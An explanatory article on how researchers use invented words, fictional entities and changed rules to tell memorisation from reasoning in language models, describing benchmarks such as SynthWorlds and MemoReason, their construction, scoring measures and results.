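# Invented stimuli as a test of memorisation and reasoning in language models

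## What are invented stimuli, and why test a language model with them?

An invented stimulus is test material that someone makes up so that it should not appear in any text a language model has learned from. It can be a word, a person, a city, a disease or a rule of arithmetic. Researchers use invented stimuli because a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may work out a right answer or may have met it in its training text, and the answer alone often doesn't show which happened.

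In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built one question in two forms. The real form asks for the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. He was born in Vancouver, which is named after the naval officer George Vancouver. Both facts are all over the web, so a model may well answer without reading anything. The invented form asks for the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan, a fictional person, was born. It comes with a set of made-up documents, one of which gives his birthplace as the city of Metronis and another of which gives the city's namesake as Altheon Metronis. With those documents, a model can find the answer in the same two steps that the Vancouver question calls for, but without them it can only guess.

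### How a model comes to know about Vancouver

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, software called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Common words stay whole, rarer words are broken into pieces, and punctuation marks become separate tokens. "Vancouver" may well be a single token, while "Metronis" is more likely to be split into two or three fragments that also appear in other words.

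Training then consists mostly of one exercise, repeated over trillions of tokens. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. No step explicitly stores the text in the model, but the model better predicts what follows "Ryan Reynolds was born in" if its weights somehow encode his birthplace, and a fact that appears in thousands of documents leads to thousands of adjustments to the weights.

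The facts and patterns that accumulate in a model's weights are called parametric knowledge ("parameter" is another word for weight). They are distinct from those in the prompt, which is the text a user supplies along with a question. Asking a question does not normally change the weights, so anything a model gets right about Derek Veylan has to come from the prompt, helped by whatever general knowledge applies to him.

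General knowledge still applies to an invented person. Gu and colleagues distinguish facts tied to a particular name, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency, from knowledge tied to no name, such as arithmetic or what an election is. Swapping the names removes only the facts tied to them. A model can still use the knowledge that people have birthplaces and that cities are sometimes named after people, so if it works out that the city is Metronis, it could make a decent guess that the namesake was somebody called Metronis.

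Most leading models are now reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They do this largely by rewarding correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so later steps can use earlier results. This helps with questions that need several steps. But a model can also write out a derivation for an answer it has memorised, so the written steps don't establish whether it worked out the answer or recalled it.

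### Three things that "memorisation" can mean

In its narrowest sense, memorisation is answering from stored training examples without working through the problem. For example, a model might reproduce the solution to a mathematics question because its training data included a web page with both the question and the solution. Most people who distrust a high score are worried about contamination, which is the presence of test items or near copies of them in the training data.

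The Vancouver question shows a looser sense. Even if that exact question was never in its training data, the model may answer without using the documents because it has already learned the two background facts. Whether this is a fault depends on what the test is for. A doctor who consults a model presumably wants it to have learned a lot of medicine, but someone testing whether it can draw conclusions from an unfamiliar report needs questions it can't answer from that knowledge.

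A model may also rely on a stock procedure. For example, it might correctly add pairs of numbers that appear nowhere in its training data, but use a routine that works only in base 10, the ordinary way of writing numbers. Calling this "memory" is slightly odd, because the model computes its answers, but the routine it has stored is narrow. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed the tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* around this possibility. One test uses ThonPy, a fictional programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items of a list from one instead of zero. A programmer who understands lists would adjust, while someone who has only absorbed how Python code usually looks would keep writing Python.

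Invented material can block one of these without blocking the others. For example, a model can still fall back on its habit of working in base 10 when the names are new, and it can still use its knowledge of Canadian geography when the number base changes.

### What counts as reasoning

The researchers who build these tests do not share a definition of reasoning. The strictest definition comes from logic, where reasoning means judging whether a conclusion necessarily follows from its premises, whether or not one believes the conclusion. Psychologists have long tested people on this with arguments that contain a meaningless word. In an example from Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014), *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, the premises are that no ice creams are vons and that some vons are hot. The proposed conclusion, that some ice creams are not hot, is true in real life but does not follow from the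 premises. In an imaginary world where vons are bowls of soup and every ice cream is hot, both premises hold but the conclusion is false. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* summarises an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in which participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

Wu and colleagues count a model as reasoning if it uses a general procedure that carries over to new conditions. They write a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub> that maps an input *x* to an output *y* under a "world" *w*, the set of conditions that people normally take for granted. For addition, *w* includes the number base. A model that has learned addition in general should do about as well when *w* changes, if the changed task is no harder, but one that has learned only the default version should do worse.

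Gu and colleagues count more things as reasoning, including common sense (hospitals have doctors), combining facts (a university with a medical school trains doctors), simple logic (a parent's parent is a grandparent) and working with dates and times.

These definitions differ in practice. A strict logician would call "hospitals have doctors" an unstated premise that the reader recalled from memory, but in the invented world of Metronis it counts as part of the reasoning. A model that can add only in base 10 would be at no disadvantage in that world, where arithmetic works as usual. Passing one of these tests therefore does not show that a model would pass another. Whether any of them shows "real" reasoning is a separate and longer dispute.

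### The wug test and the nonword tradition

The idea of testing with made-up material comes from the study of people. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psycholinguist Jean Berko tested whether young children have rules for plurals and past tenses or just remember the forms they have heard. A child may have memorised "witches" as the plural of "witch", but could not have memorised "gutches" as the plural of "gutch", because Berko made up the word "gutch".

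Jean Berko used nonce words, which follow the sound patterns of English but mean nothing. She put them on picture cards, along with a few real words for comparison, and showed the cards to about eighty children between four and seven. The most famous card shows one bird-like animal and then two. The experimenter read "This is a wug", and the child had to complete a sentence about the two animals. Berko treated the answers of twelve college graduates as correct.

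In Berko's study, 91% of the children gave "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug", so they plainly had a rule for forming plurals. The same proportion could give "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only 36% said "tasses" when Berko showed them a "tass", a word she had modelled on "glass". Most of them evidently knew the word "glasses" but couldn't extend its pattern to a new word. A test that used only real words would not have revealed this.

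Asked for the plural of "tass", 62% of the children wrongly said "two tass", and said it with conviction. Berko concluded that they were following a simpler rule than adults do, roughly that a hissing sound at the end makes a word plural, so "tass" is plural already. A wrong answer on an invented item can therefore mean that somebody has a different rule, rather than no rule. Asked for the past tense of "gling", 75% of the adults said "glang" or "glung". They could not have remembered these forms, but they modelled them on words they did remember, such as "rang" and "clung".

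Invented words were an old tool by then, and their first famous use was to study memory. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), built about 2,300 syllables by placing a vowel sound between two consonants, and learned series of them by heart. He wanted material free of the associations that poetry and prose carry. He admitted that it was "still far from ideal". Some series were much easier to learn than others, for reasons he could not identify, and he suspected that his native language favoured certain combinations of letters.

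Psycholinguists now routinely use nonce words, which they usually call "pseudowords" or "nonwords". In the lexical decision task, a standard use, people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the invented words can fail. If they all look like DZGLS, participants can just check for a vowel instead of reading the string. If they are too close to real words, participants can recognise the original, as with "abdomen" in "addomen". The paper's own program builds each word from overlapping three-letter pieces of several real words, so "tensus" draws on the French words "tennis", "pensée", "consul" and "dessus".

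Schools and clinics use invented words for the same reason. England's reading check for six-year-olds contains 20 real words and 20 invented ones. The invented words are included because they "will be new to all children", according to the *Assessment framework for the development of the year 1 phonics screening check* (2012), so a child has to sound them out instead of recognising them by sight. The rules exclude invented words that sound like real ones, such as "beek", and each invented word comes with a picture of an imaginary creature so that the child does not try to match it to a word they know. *Dissociated repetition deficits in aphasia can reflect flexible interactions* describes two people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, who repeated 80 and 77 out of 80 real words but only 64 and 34 out of 80 invented ones. Healthy people averaged almost 79 on the invented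 words.

### The main kinds of invented material

Four kinds turn up again and again in tests of language models.

- New names: the evaluator puts fictional entities or nonce words in place of real ones and keeps the facts that connect them. In Gu and colleagues' documents Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale.
- Changed rules: a counterfactual variant is a familiar task in which one normally assumed rule is different. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, the sum of 46 and 35 is 82, whereas the habits of ordinary arithmetic give 81.
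- Replaced symbols: obfuscation swaps every meaningful term for an unfamiliar one, consistently, and keeps the logic of the problem. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, "put the red block on the blue block" might become "vorn the dax on the fep", with the rules of the puzzle rewritten to match.
- Fabricated premises: the question itself contains a false assumption, often that some non-existent thing exists. "What is the usual treatment for Tervane syndrome?" is an example, since there is no such syndrome.

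In 1928, a researcher named Wilkins gave people logic problems in four versions, as Parrott (1967) recounts in *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*. One version used familiar material, one used letters ("all A is B"), one used made-up terms ("all zygatropes are metathanes") and one used obviously false statements ("all metal is wet"). Wilkins found the familiar problems easier than the false ones. Parrott objected that the logical structure of those two versions did not match exactly, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the content. The same objection can apply to any comparison between a familiar problem and an invented version of it, and much of the work of building and scoring such tests goes into addressing it.

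Some stimuli are also more invented than others. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 is not new, that some programming languages number their lists from one, and that their chess problems, which swap the starting positions of knights and bishops, use a setup found in a real variant. These conditions are rarer than the defaults but may still appear in the training data. A newly made-up name is less likely to have appeared there, at least until someone publishes the test.

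Metronis, base 9 and the dax all come with enough information for a model to work out the correct answer, but fabricated premises do not. For example, a model cannot work out the treatment for Tervane syndrome, because the syndrome is invented. The right response is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by pointing out that the thing is unknown or does not exist. The failure to look for is confabulation, which is a fluent, confident answer with no basis in fact or in the prompt.

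## How is such a test built and scored?

The usual answer to Parrott's objection today is a paired design, in which every familiar item has an invented counterpart with the same logical structure. Building the counterpart takes more work than a simple find-and-replace, which would break the dependencies between names and numbers in the real text.

### From a familiar text to its invented twin

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, which most models have presumably seen in training. Each text has twelve questions. Some ask for a stated fact, and others require an inference, such as a calculation or a comparison of dates. For a third of the questions, the answer changes when the names and numbers in the text change. For another third it stays the same, and the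 rest have no answer in the text.

The team next marked everything that might change. They sorted names and numbers into 14 types, such as person, place, company and law, and linked all mentions of the same thing, so that if Marie Curie is replaced, a later "Curie" changes too. Some descriptions identify the original even without a name, so the annotators broadened phrases like "the greatest sprinter".

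They then wrote rules for each text that any replacement has to satisfy:

- If a text reports nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the new numbers must also add up.
- "The 10 selected players" needs a number of at least two, because "players" is plural.
- Events stay in order, and "a year later" still means exactly one year. A date must fall in the century that the text gives for it.
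- New values stay fairly close to the old ones, so that nobody lives to 800.
- The word for a country's people must come from the name of the same invented country.

A solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of equations and limits, picked the new values. The team used it to make ten invented versions of each text.

Gu and colleagues treat time more simply, adding 39 years to every date, which preserves order and intervals. They leave out heights, populations and similar figures, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under another name. New numbers can make a sum slightly harder or easier than the original, and leaving figures out limits the possible questions.

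Gu and colleagues also have a language model write the invented document first, and only then insert the real names. A model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data, but it has no such facts about a country that doesn't exist.

Disguising letters rather than whole words can require much more specialised rules. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which pupils work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. The team disguised each language by swapping its letters. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after a word whose last vowel is *e* or *i*, but *-suz* after *o* or *u*. Shuffling the vowels freely would hide that pattern and might make the puzzle unsolvable, so the team moved such pairs as units. They wrote separate rules for every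 puzzle and did not change borrowed words that a solver might need, such as *bòkòsè*, which many contestants had taken to mean "box".

### Making up the words and names

One method builds words letter by letter. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new facts undermine it. It uses the invented names Kitylu, Atool and Deraw to keep a model from answering from memory, as it could with the fact that penguins cannot fly.

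Sadhu and colleagues made these words with a character-level Markov model, a program that counts how often each letter follows each short run of letters in a list of real words. To make a new word, it repeatedly picks the next letter at random, weighted by the counts for the latest run. After "st", for example, it will often pick "r" and hardly ever "q". They kept separate counts for the beginnings, middles and ends of words, since "ng" can end an English word but not start one. They also smoothed the counts, which gives combinations missing from the list a small probability. Finally, they filtered out real English words and any strings with repeated characters or unpronounceable runs of consonants.

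Sadhu and colleagues write that such words "carry no prior semantics in any trained model". This seems too strong, because "atool" contains "tool", and their example uses "atool" as the name of a kind of tool.

Other researchers filter more strictly. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes a set of invented words from Wuggy, a popular generator that recombines parts of syllables. The set excludes any word that was one letter away from a dictionary word, shared a stem with one or sounded like one. But *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) points out that Wuggy matches real words on pairs of neighbouring sounds and not on triples, so a model might tell real words from invented ones by their triples alone. That study generated five times as many candidates as it needed and matched them to real words on length and on how typical their sound sequences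 were.

A second method recombines parts of real words and phrases. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) joined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, it combined a common frame, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word, such as "Wagner". The results look like terms from a real field, which makes them useful for testing whether a model will describe something that doesn't exist. But the parts keep their meanings, so a doctor who knows that levamisole is a real drug could reasonably guess that the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" means a skin inflammation it causes.

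The third method is to ask a language model for names. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft 15 candidates for each person, place or organisation. They told it to avoid ordinary names like Lucien, endings like "-bridge", and names that clash with the text, such as a monarchist-sounding name for a left-wing party. This method suits running prose, where an invented bank needs a name that sounds like a bank's. However, a model might handle names generated by its own model family more easily, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models tested. The team replies that web searches, human reviewers and fixed rules decided which names to accept. These checks address bias in the selection, but they don't entirely rule out that the names were more familiar to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

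### Checking that the thing does not exist

Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each of their 109,573 candidates and rejected the 31,001 (28%) that appeared at least once. More than 5,500 of these appeared over a thousand times, so recombining real words produces real terms quite often.

Jung and Gonen call the absence of a match "a reasonable proxy for non-existence", but it cannot prove that a candidate doesn't exist. An exact-match search finds only the same string of characters. They tried four patterns of capital letters, but the search would still miss a plural, a hyphenated form, a different word order or a translation. Most of the tested models were also not trained on Dolma, which contains nothing written after its compilers collected it. Of the rejected candidates, 3,402 appeared exactly once, which suggests that a larger collection would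 have ruled out more.

Real words can also be too rare to appear in a frequency list. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models on 429 rare words, six of which had a frequency of zero in a standard list. An invented word would also have scored zero, so it took dictionaries to confirm that all six were real.

How much this matters depends on the test. If a town called Metronis exists, a question that supplies its own documents about Metronis probably still works. But if "levamisole dermatitis" appears in a medical journal that isn't in Dolma, a scorer would mark a model's correct description of it as confabulation.

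A replacement name can also fail by hinting at the original. Gu and colleagues give the example of Tokyo becoming Torioka, which still sounds Japanese. They told a model that each page described something real under a changed name, asked it to guess the original, and deleted the pages where it succeeded. They also removed pages where an ordinary word could reveal the original name, as "einsteinium" does for Einstein.

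### Checking that people can still solve it

Software can check that dates are in order, but it is much worse at detecting that a question has become ambiguous. In *MemoReason*, a language model drafted the markings, rules and questions, and 15 people then spent about 200 hours correcting them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes. A later audit still found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set, which the team corrected. Errors on that scale could matter when the effect under study is only a few percentage points.

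Khouja and colleagues had two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists audit a sample of the disguised puzzles, and the medallists confirmed that the same steps still solved them. The team also gave 172 people either an original or a disguised puzzle, drawn from a set of six fairly easy ones. Performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. People evidently find odd spelling a little harder even when the logic is unchanged, so a small drop in a model's score needn't mean that it had been relying on memory.

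### Turning answers into measures

Scoring starts with deciding which answers count as correct. Tighidet and colleagues accept exact matches and have a second language model judge whether any other answer means the same as the correct one. The second model agreed with a human on all 200 sampled answers. Khouja and colleagues give no credit for near misses, because a model can get close by copying. One puzzle asks for "your iguana" in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The right answer is *kahmanama*. A model that wrote *kahmana* had most of the letters right because the puzzle supplies *kahma* for "iguana", but it had the grammar wrong.

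Let *A*<sub>fam</sub> be the share of familiar items that a model answers correctly, and *A*<sub>inv</sub> the share of their invented twins. The simplest measure is the familiarity gap:

familiarity gap = *A*<sub>fam</sub> − *A*<sub>inv</sub>

Gu and colleagues call this the knowledge advantage gap. A drop from 98% to 96% and a drop from 60% to 58% both give a gap of two points, yet in the first case the model makes twice as many mistakes. The error ratio picks this up:

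error ratio = (1 − *A*<sub>inv</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>fam</sub>)

The ratio is 2 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. But when a model makes very few mistakes on familiar items, one more or one fewer can change the ratio a lot.

A small gap can mean that a model handles new material as well as old, or that it does badly on both. A model that guesses at random among four options will score about 25% on each set and show little or no gap. In *MemoReason*, Gemma-4-26B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same gap (1.34 and 1.37 points), but Gemma gets 86% of the invented items right and Llama only 77%. Their error ratios are also close (1.11 and 1.06), so reports of the gap should always include accuracy on the invented items.

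The shortcut rate looks at the content of the mistakes:

shortcut rate = wrong answers on invented items that give the real-world answer / all wrong answers on invented items

Suppose the answer to a question is 1969 in the real text and 1974 in the invented one. Given the invented text, a model that answers 1969 may have recalled the real fact, while one that answers 1975 has made some other mistake. Telling these mistakes apart requires questions whose answers change between the texts, and it works poorly when few answers are possible. If the answer to a yes-or-no question flips, every wrong answer will match the real text.

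The score also depends on the method of averaging. In one analysis, Tighidet and colleagues calculate the rate for each question and then average over all questions, counting any question without mistakes as zero. If a model fails on 10 out of 100 questions and gives the real-world answer each time it fails, the formula above yields 100%, but their average yields 10%.

When each item has several disguises, one can also take the worst score:

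worst score = average over items of the lowest score on any version of the item

By this measure GPT-5 scores 0.29 on the disguised puzzles of Khouja and colleagues, compared with its average of 0.48. The measure rewards consistency, but it also penalises ordinary unreliability. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would solve all six versions of a puzzle only about 26% of the time, and less often if there were more versions. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions per puzzle.

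For questions with fabricated premises, the score is instead the share on which the model abstains. The test must also include real items, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, from psychology, offers a way to combine the results on fabricated and real items.

### A worked example

Imagine 200 pairs with these results:

| | Invented item right | Invented item wrong | Total |
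|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar item right** | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| **Familiar item wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy is 180/200 = 90% on the familiar items and 160/200 = 80% on the invented ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. The error ratio is 20% / 10% = 2. If 4 of the 40 wrong answers on invented items matched the real-world answer, the shortcut rate would be 10%.

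Could the gap be luck? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 160 pairs in which the model got both items right or both wrong, since these don't favour either kind. That leaves 40 pairs. If familiarity made no difference, they should split roughly 20 to 20, but they split 30 to 10. The test statistic is

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.002. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in a thousand tests.

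In 10 pairs in the table, the model solved only the invented item, so some answers change for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The 30 pairs in which it solved only the familiar item therefore don't show that it had memorised 30 answers. Tighidet and colleagues report changes in both directions as flip rates. Here, the model got the invented version wrong for 30 of the 180 familiar items it solved (17%), and the familiar version wrong for 10 of the 160 invented items it solved (6%).

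McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 20 documents with ten questions each, and all 30 losses come from three of those documents, perhaps because their replacements were confusing. The evidence is then much weaker than it would normally be with a p-value of 0.002, because it rests on three texts rather than 30 independent failures.

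Resampling whole documents, a form of the bootstrap method, deals with this. A program draws 20 documents at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each document's questions. It calculates the gap and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In this example about 4% of the draws would miss all three troublesome documents and show no gap in favour of familiar items, so the interval would include zero. Tighidet and colleagues resample whole documents for this reason, and Sadhu and colleagues resample whole conversations.

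### Removing the context, and keeping the questions the same

One control removes the information needed to solve the items. If the invented items block memory, scores on them should fall to the level of guessing, while any success on the familiar items shows what the model can do without that information. Khouja and colleagues tried this on two models. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original puzzle answers right but only 2% of the disguised ones, and Llama-3.3-70B got 5% and 3%. GPT-4o could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without this information, presumably because it had learned Welsh. Many of the correct answers on the disguised puzzles look like guesses, since both models did better on single-digit answers than on longer ones. When Gu and colleagues removed the documents, scores on the invented questions also fell to nearly zero.

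This control doesn't rule out subtler help from memory when the text is restored. If the invented material is a changed rule, evaluators can add a comprehension check, a simple question that shows whether the model understands the rule at all.

None of these measures helps much if the familiar and invented questions differ in other ways. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind ThonPy, had a language model rewrite 300 Wikipedia passages with altered names and facts, then write 900 questions about the new passages, divided equally into questions that need two, three and four steps. For comparison, they took 900 questions about real facts from three existing collections. Models did worse on the new questions, and the team took this as a sign that familiar material inflates scores.

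Tighidet and colleagues object that the whole difference in scores could come from the questions themselves. If the existing questions have fewer steps or clearer wording, models would score higher on them even with no memory of the facts. This seems to me a valid objection to the design, though it doesn't prove that familiarity played no part, and the paired texts in *MemoReason* show a gap in the same direction. But *CofCA* doesn't pair its invented questions with real ones, so its data can't be used to calculate a flip rate or a shortcut rate.

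## What happens when real names and facts are replaced by invented ones?

The effect depends mostly on whether the model is given the right text. A model can answer almost nothing about an invented world without one. When the text was supplied, models did somewhat worse on the invented version in one paired test and as well or better in another.

### Two worlds with the same structure

Gu and colleagues turned about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into two collections of more than 6,000 pages each. The collections differ only in their names and dates. The team then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that need facts from two to four pages, such as a question about the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds (or Derek Veylan) was born.

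They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. It combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "George Vancouver", a model that answers "Vancouver" scores 67 out of 100.

Each model answered under four conditions: with only the question, with the results of a single search, with the option to alternate between searching and reasoning, and with ten documents that included all the necessary ones. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5-mini and the familiarity gap (real minus invented) for all four models.

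| What the model had | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | GPT-5-mini gap | Gemini-2.0-Flash gap | gpt-oss-20b gap | gpt-oss-120b gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Repeated search | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| Right documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

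Given only the question, the models scored around 20 on real names and below 2 on invented ones, so the invented names did stop them from answering from memorised facts.

A single search raised scores in both worlds, but more in the real one. If the search finds Ryan Reynolds's page but misses the page on Vancouver, the model may still be able to supply from its training who gave the city its name. A model that has found only Derek Veylan's page can't fill the gap this way, because the missing fact is invented. The search also worked less well on invented names. On average, its first five results included 56% of the necessary pages in the real world and 45% in the invented one. The search program uses a language model to index the pages, and Gu and colleagues suspect that such programs perform poorly on unfamiliar material.

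Repeated searching narrowed the gap between real and invented names. Once GPT-5-mini has read that Derek Veylan comes from Metronis, it can search for Metronis, and its score on invented names rose from 24 to 38. For OpenAI's two freely downloadable gpt-oss models, the gap narrowed mostly because they did worse on real names. They had trouble with the required format, and their scores on real names fell by 10 and 5 points.

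When the models received the right documents, the gap closed or reversed. The difference is small enough to be noise for GPT-5-mini, but not for the other three. Gu and colleagues think stored knowledge distracts a model from the text when the names are real. The scoring may also contribute, because many real things have several names and a model loses points for giving a correct name that differs from the one in the document. This can hardly happen with an invented thing.

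In the second task, navigation, a model has to get from one page to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton's to Ryan Reynolds's. It has 30 steps, and the shortest route typically takes five. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded in 51% of real cases and 20% of invented ones. When it could also read the pages, it succeeded in 52% and 31%. Across all six models that tried this task, the gap between real and invented cases was 15 to 31 percentage points with links only and 9 to 22 with the page text.

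The gap persists even when the text is available because the model can't see from a page's text what lies behind its links. One model, on its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page the model had visited mentioned Belgium. With links only, GPT-5-mini used at least one such outside name in 48% of its steps in the real world. Using knowledge this way is sensible, and a person would do the same. The navigation gap therefore measures how much background knowledge helps, and it is poor evidence that models reason worse about invented places.

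### The same text with different names

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models on 1,200 questions about real Wikipedia introductions and on ten invented versions of each. They gave the models the text with every question.

In one invented text, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and Tarvien Molquesp forms the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. Asked how many years separated the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9 instead of 11. The original text is evidently about France, where 14 years passed between the liberation of 1944 and de Gaulle's Fifth Republic, so the model's wrong answer was not the real-world one either.

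The next table shows accuracy on all questions, then the drop in accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers. The last column is the shortcut rate (wrong answers that match the real world) on the same reasoning questions.

| Model | Real text (%) | Invented text (%) | Loss on reasoning questions with changed answers (points) | Shortcut rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
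| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.67 | 90.28 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.75 | 87.65 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

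All nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on the reasoning questions whose answers changed, and none of these losses is probably due to chance. The overall losses are smaller because the answer changes in only a third of the questions. On questions whose answer stays the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models showed a clear loss. The error rate rose even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the table, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

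Scores fell most, by 7 to 16 points, on questions that call for an inference other than a calculation or a comparison of dates. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that scores on arithmetic fell less because models are trained on so much of it, while other inferences follow less regular patterns.

But some of the loss may have little to do with reasoning. The test also includes questions that only require the model to find the answer in the text and copy it. When that answer changed, every model did worse, six of them clearly. gpt-oss-120b lost 7.8 points on these questions, almost exactly as much as on the reasoning questions. Models may find it harder to keep track of who is who when every name is unfamiliar, whether they then have to reason about the information or just copy it.

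More thinking did not close the gap between real and invented questions. The reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think beat its non-reasoning counterpart, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, by 15.0 points on real reasoning questions and by 12.6 on invented ones, so its advantage was slightly larger where the names were familiar. For gpt-oss-20b, which has adjustable reasoning effort, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, a change small enough to be chance.

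Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the gap is largest for texts full of very common names, as one might expect if exposure in training causes it. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data are public, and found no clear relation (the correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). The check is fairly weak, because they chose only famous subjects and averaged the name counts over each text.

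### Texts that are only partly invented

The team also replaced only some of the names and numbers, from 10% to 90%. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half. For six of the seven models they tested this way, accuracy was lowest at 50% or 80%, then recovered slightly when everything was invented.

A conflict between the facts a model has stored and those stated in the text could explain this. If the French text still had de Gaulle founding the Fifth Republic, but in 1949, the familiar names would call up the stored date, 1958, and the model would have to use the date in the text instead. If Tarvien Molquesp founds the Sovereign Pact Stability Council, the names are less likely to call up 1958. Full replacement therefore makes the text as unfamiliar as possible, but it removes much of the conflict.

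The explanation is plausible, but the effect is very small. Six models recovered by between 0.42 and 0.87 percentage points, and the seventh, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.67% to 91.88% at 80% replacement and ended at 92.30%. Tighidet and colleagues have not established that the recovery is more than chance, or what causes it.

A separate experiment kept every name and changed only the numbers and dates, which should often make the text conflict with facts the models had stored. If those facts were overriding the text, many wrong answers should have matched the real world. The average rate of such matches was only 2.0% to 3.2% across four models. Averaging by question lowers these figures, but they still give no sign of wholesale copying from memory. The conflict might affect a model in subtler ways, for example by making it mix up which date belongs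 to which event.

It is also unclear whether changing names or changing numbers matters more. On questions whose answer stays the same, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and showed no clear loss when only the numbers did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the reverse pattern, losing 4.5 points when only the numbers changed.

### Why the two tests disagree

When models were given the right text, Gu and colleagues found no advantage for real names, while Tighidet and colleagues found one in every model. Both teams tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. These two models did 9 to 10 points better on invented names in Gu and colleagues' test and about 3 points worse in Tighidet and colleagues' test. The teams used different scoring methods, so the sizes of these gaps aren't comparable.

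The most likely explanation for the gap in *MemoReason* is the wording of the texts. Its real texts are Wikipedia introductions, so a model reading about France benefits from familiar sentences as well as familiar names. In *SynthWorlds*, a language model wrote the pages from a list of facts, so the sentences are new in both worlds and a model can benefit only from familiar names.

The invented texts in *MemoReason* may also be easier to recognise. Anyone who knows French history can recognise Velanthor as France, and a model that partly recognises it may face the same kind of conflict as in a partly replaced text. Gu and colleagues deleted every page whose subject a model could guess.

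The two studies also differ in their use of numbers. Tighidet and colleagues changed quantities and asked for calculations with them, whereas Gu and colleagues left most quantities out, so harder calculations could lower scores only in *MemoReason*. But harder calculations can't explain the whole gap, since the largest losses came on inferences that involve no calculation.

Gu and colleagues had the models reason in writing before they answered, while Tighidet and colleagues asked for a single line with no explanation. More reasoning did not narrow the gap for OLMo-3-7B-Think or for gpt-oss-20b at higher effort. This is evidence against the difference in method being important, although written steps might help a model keep unfamiliar names straight.

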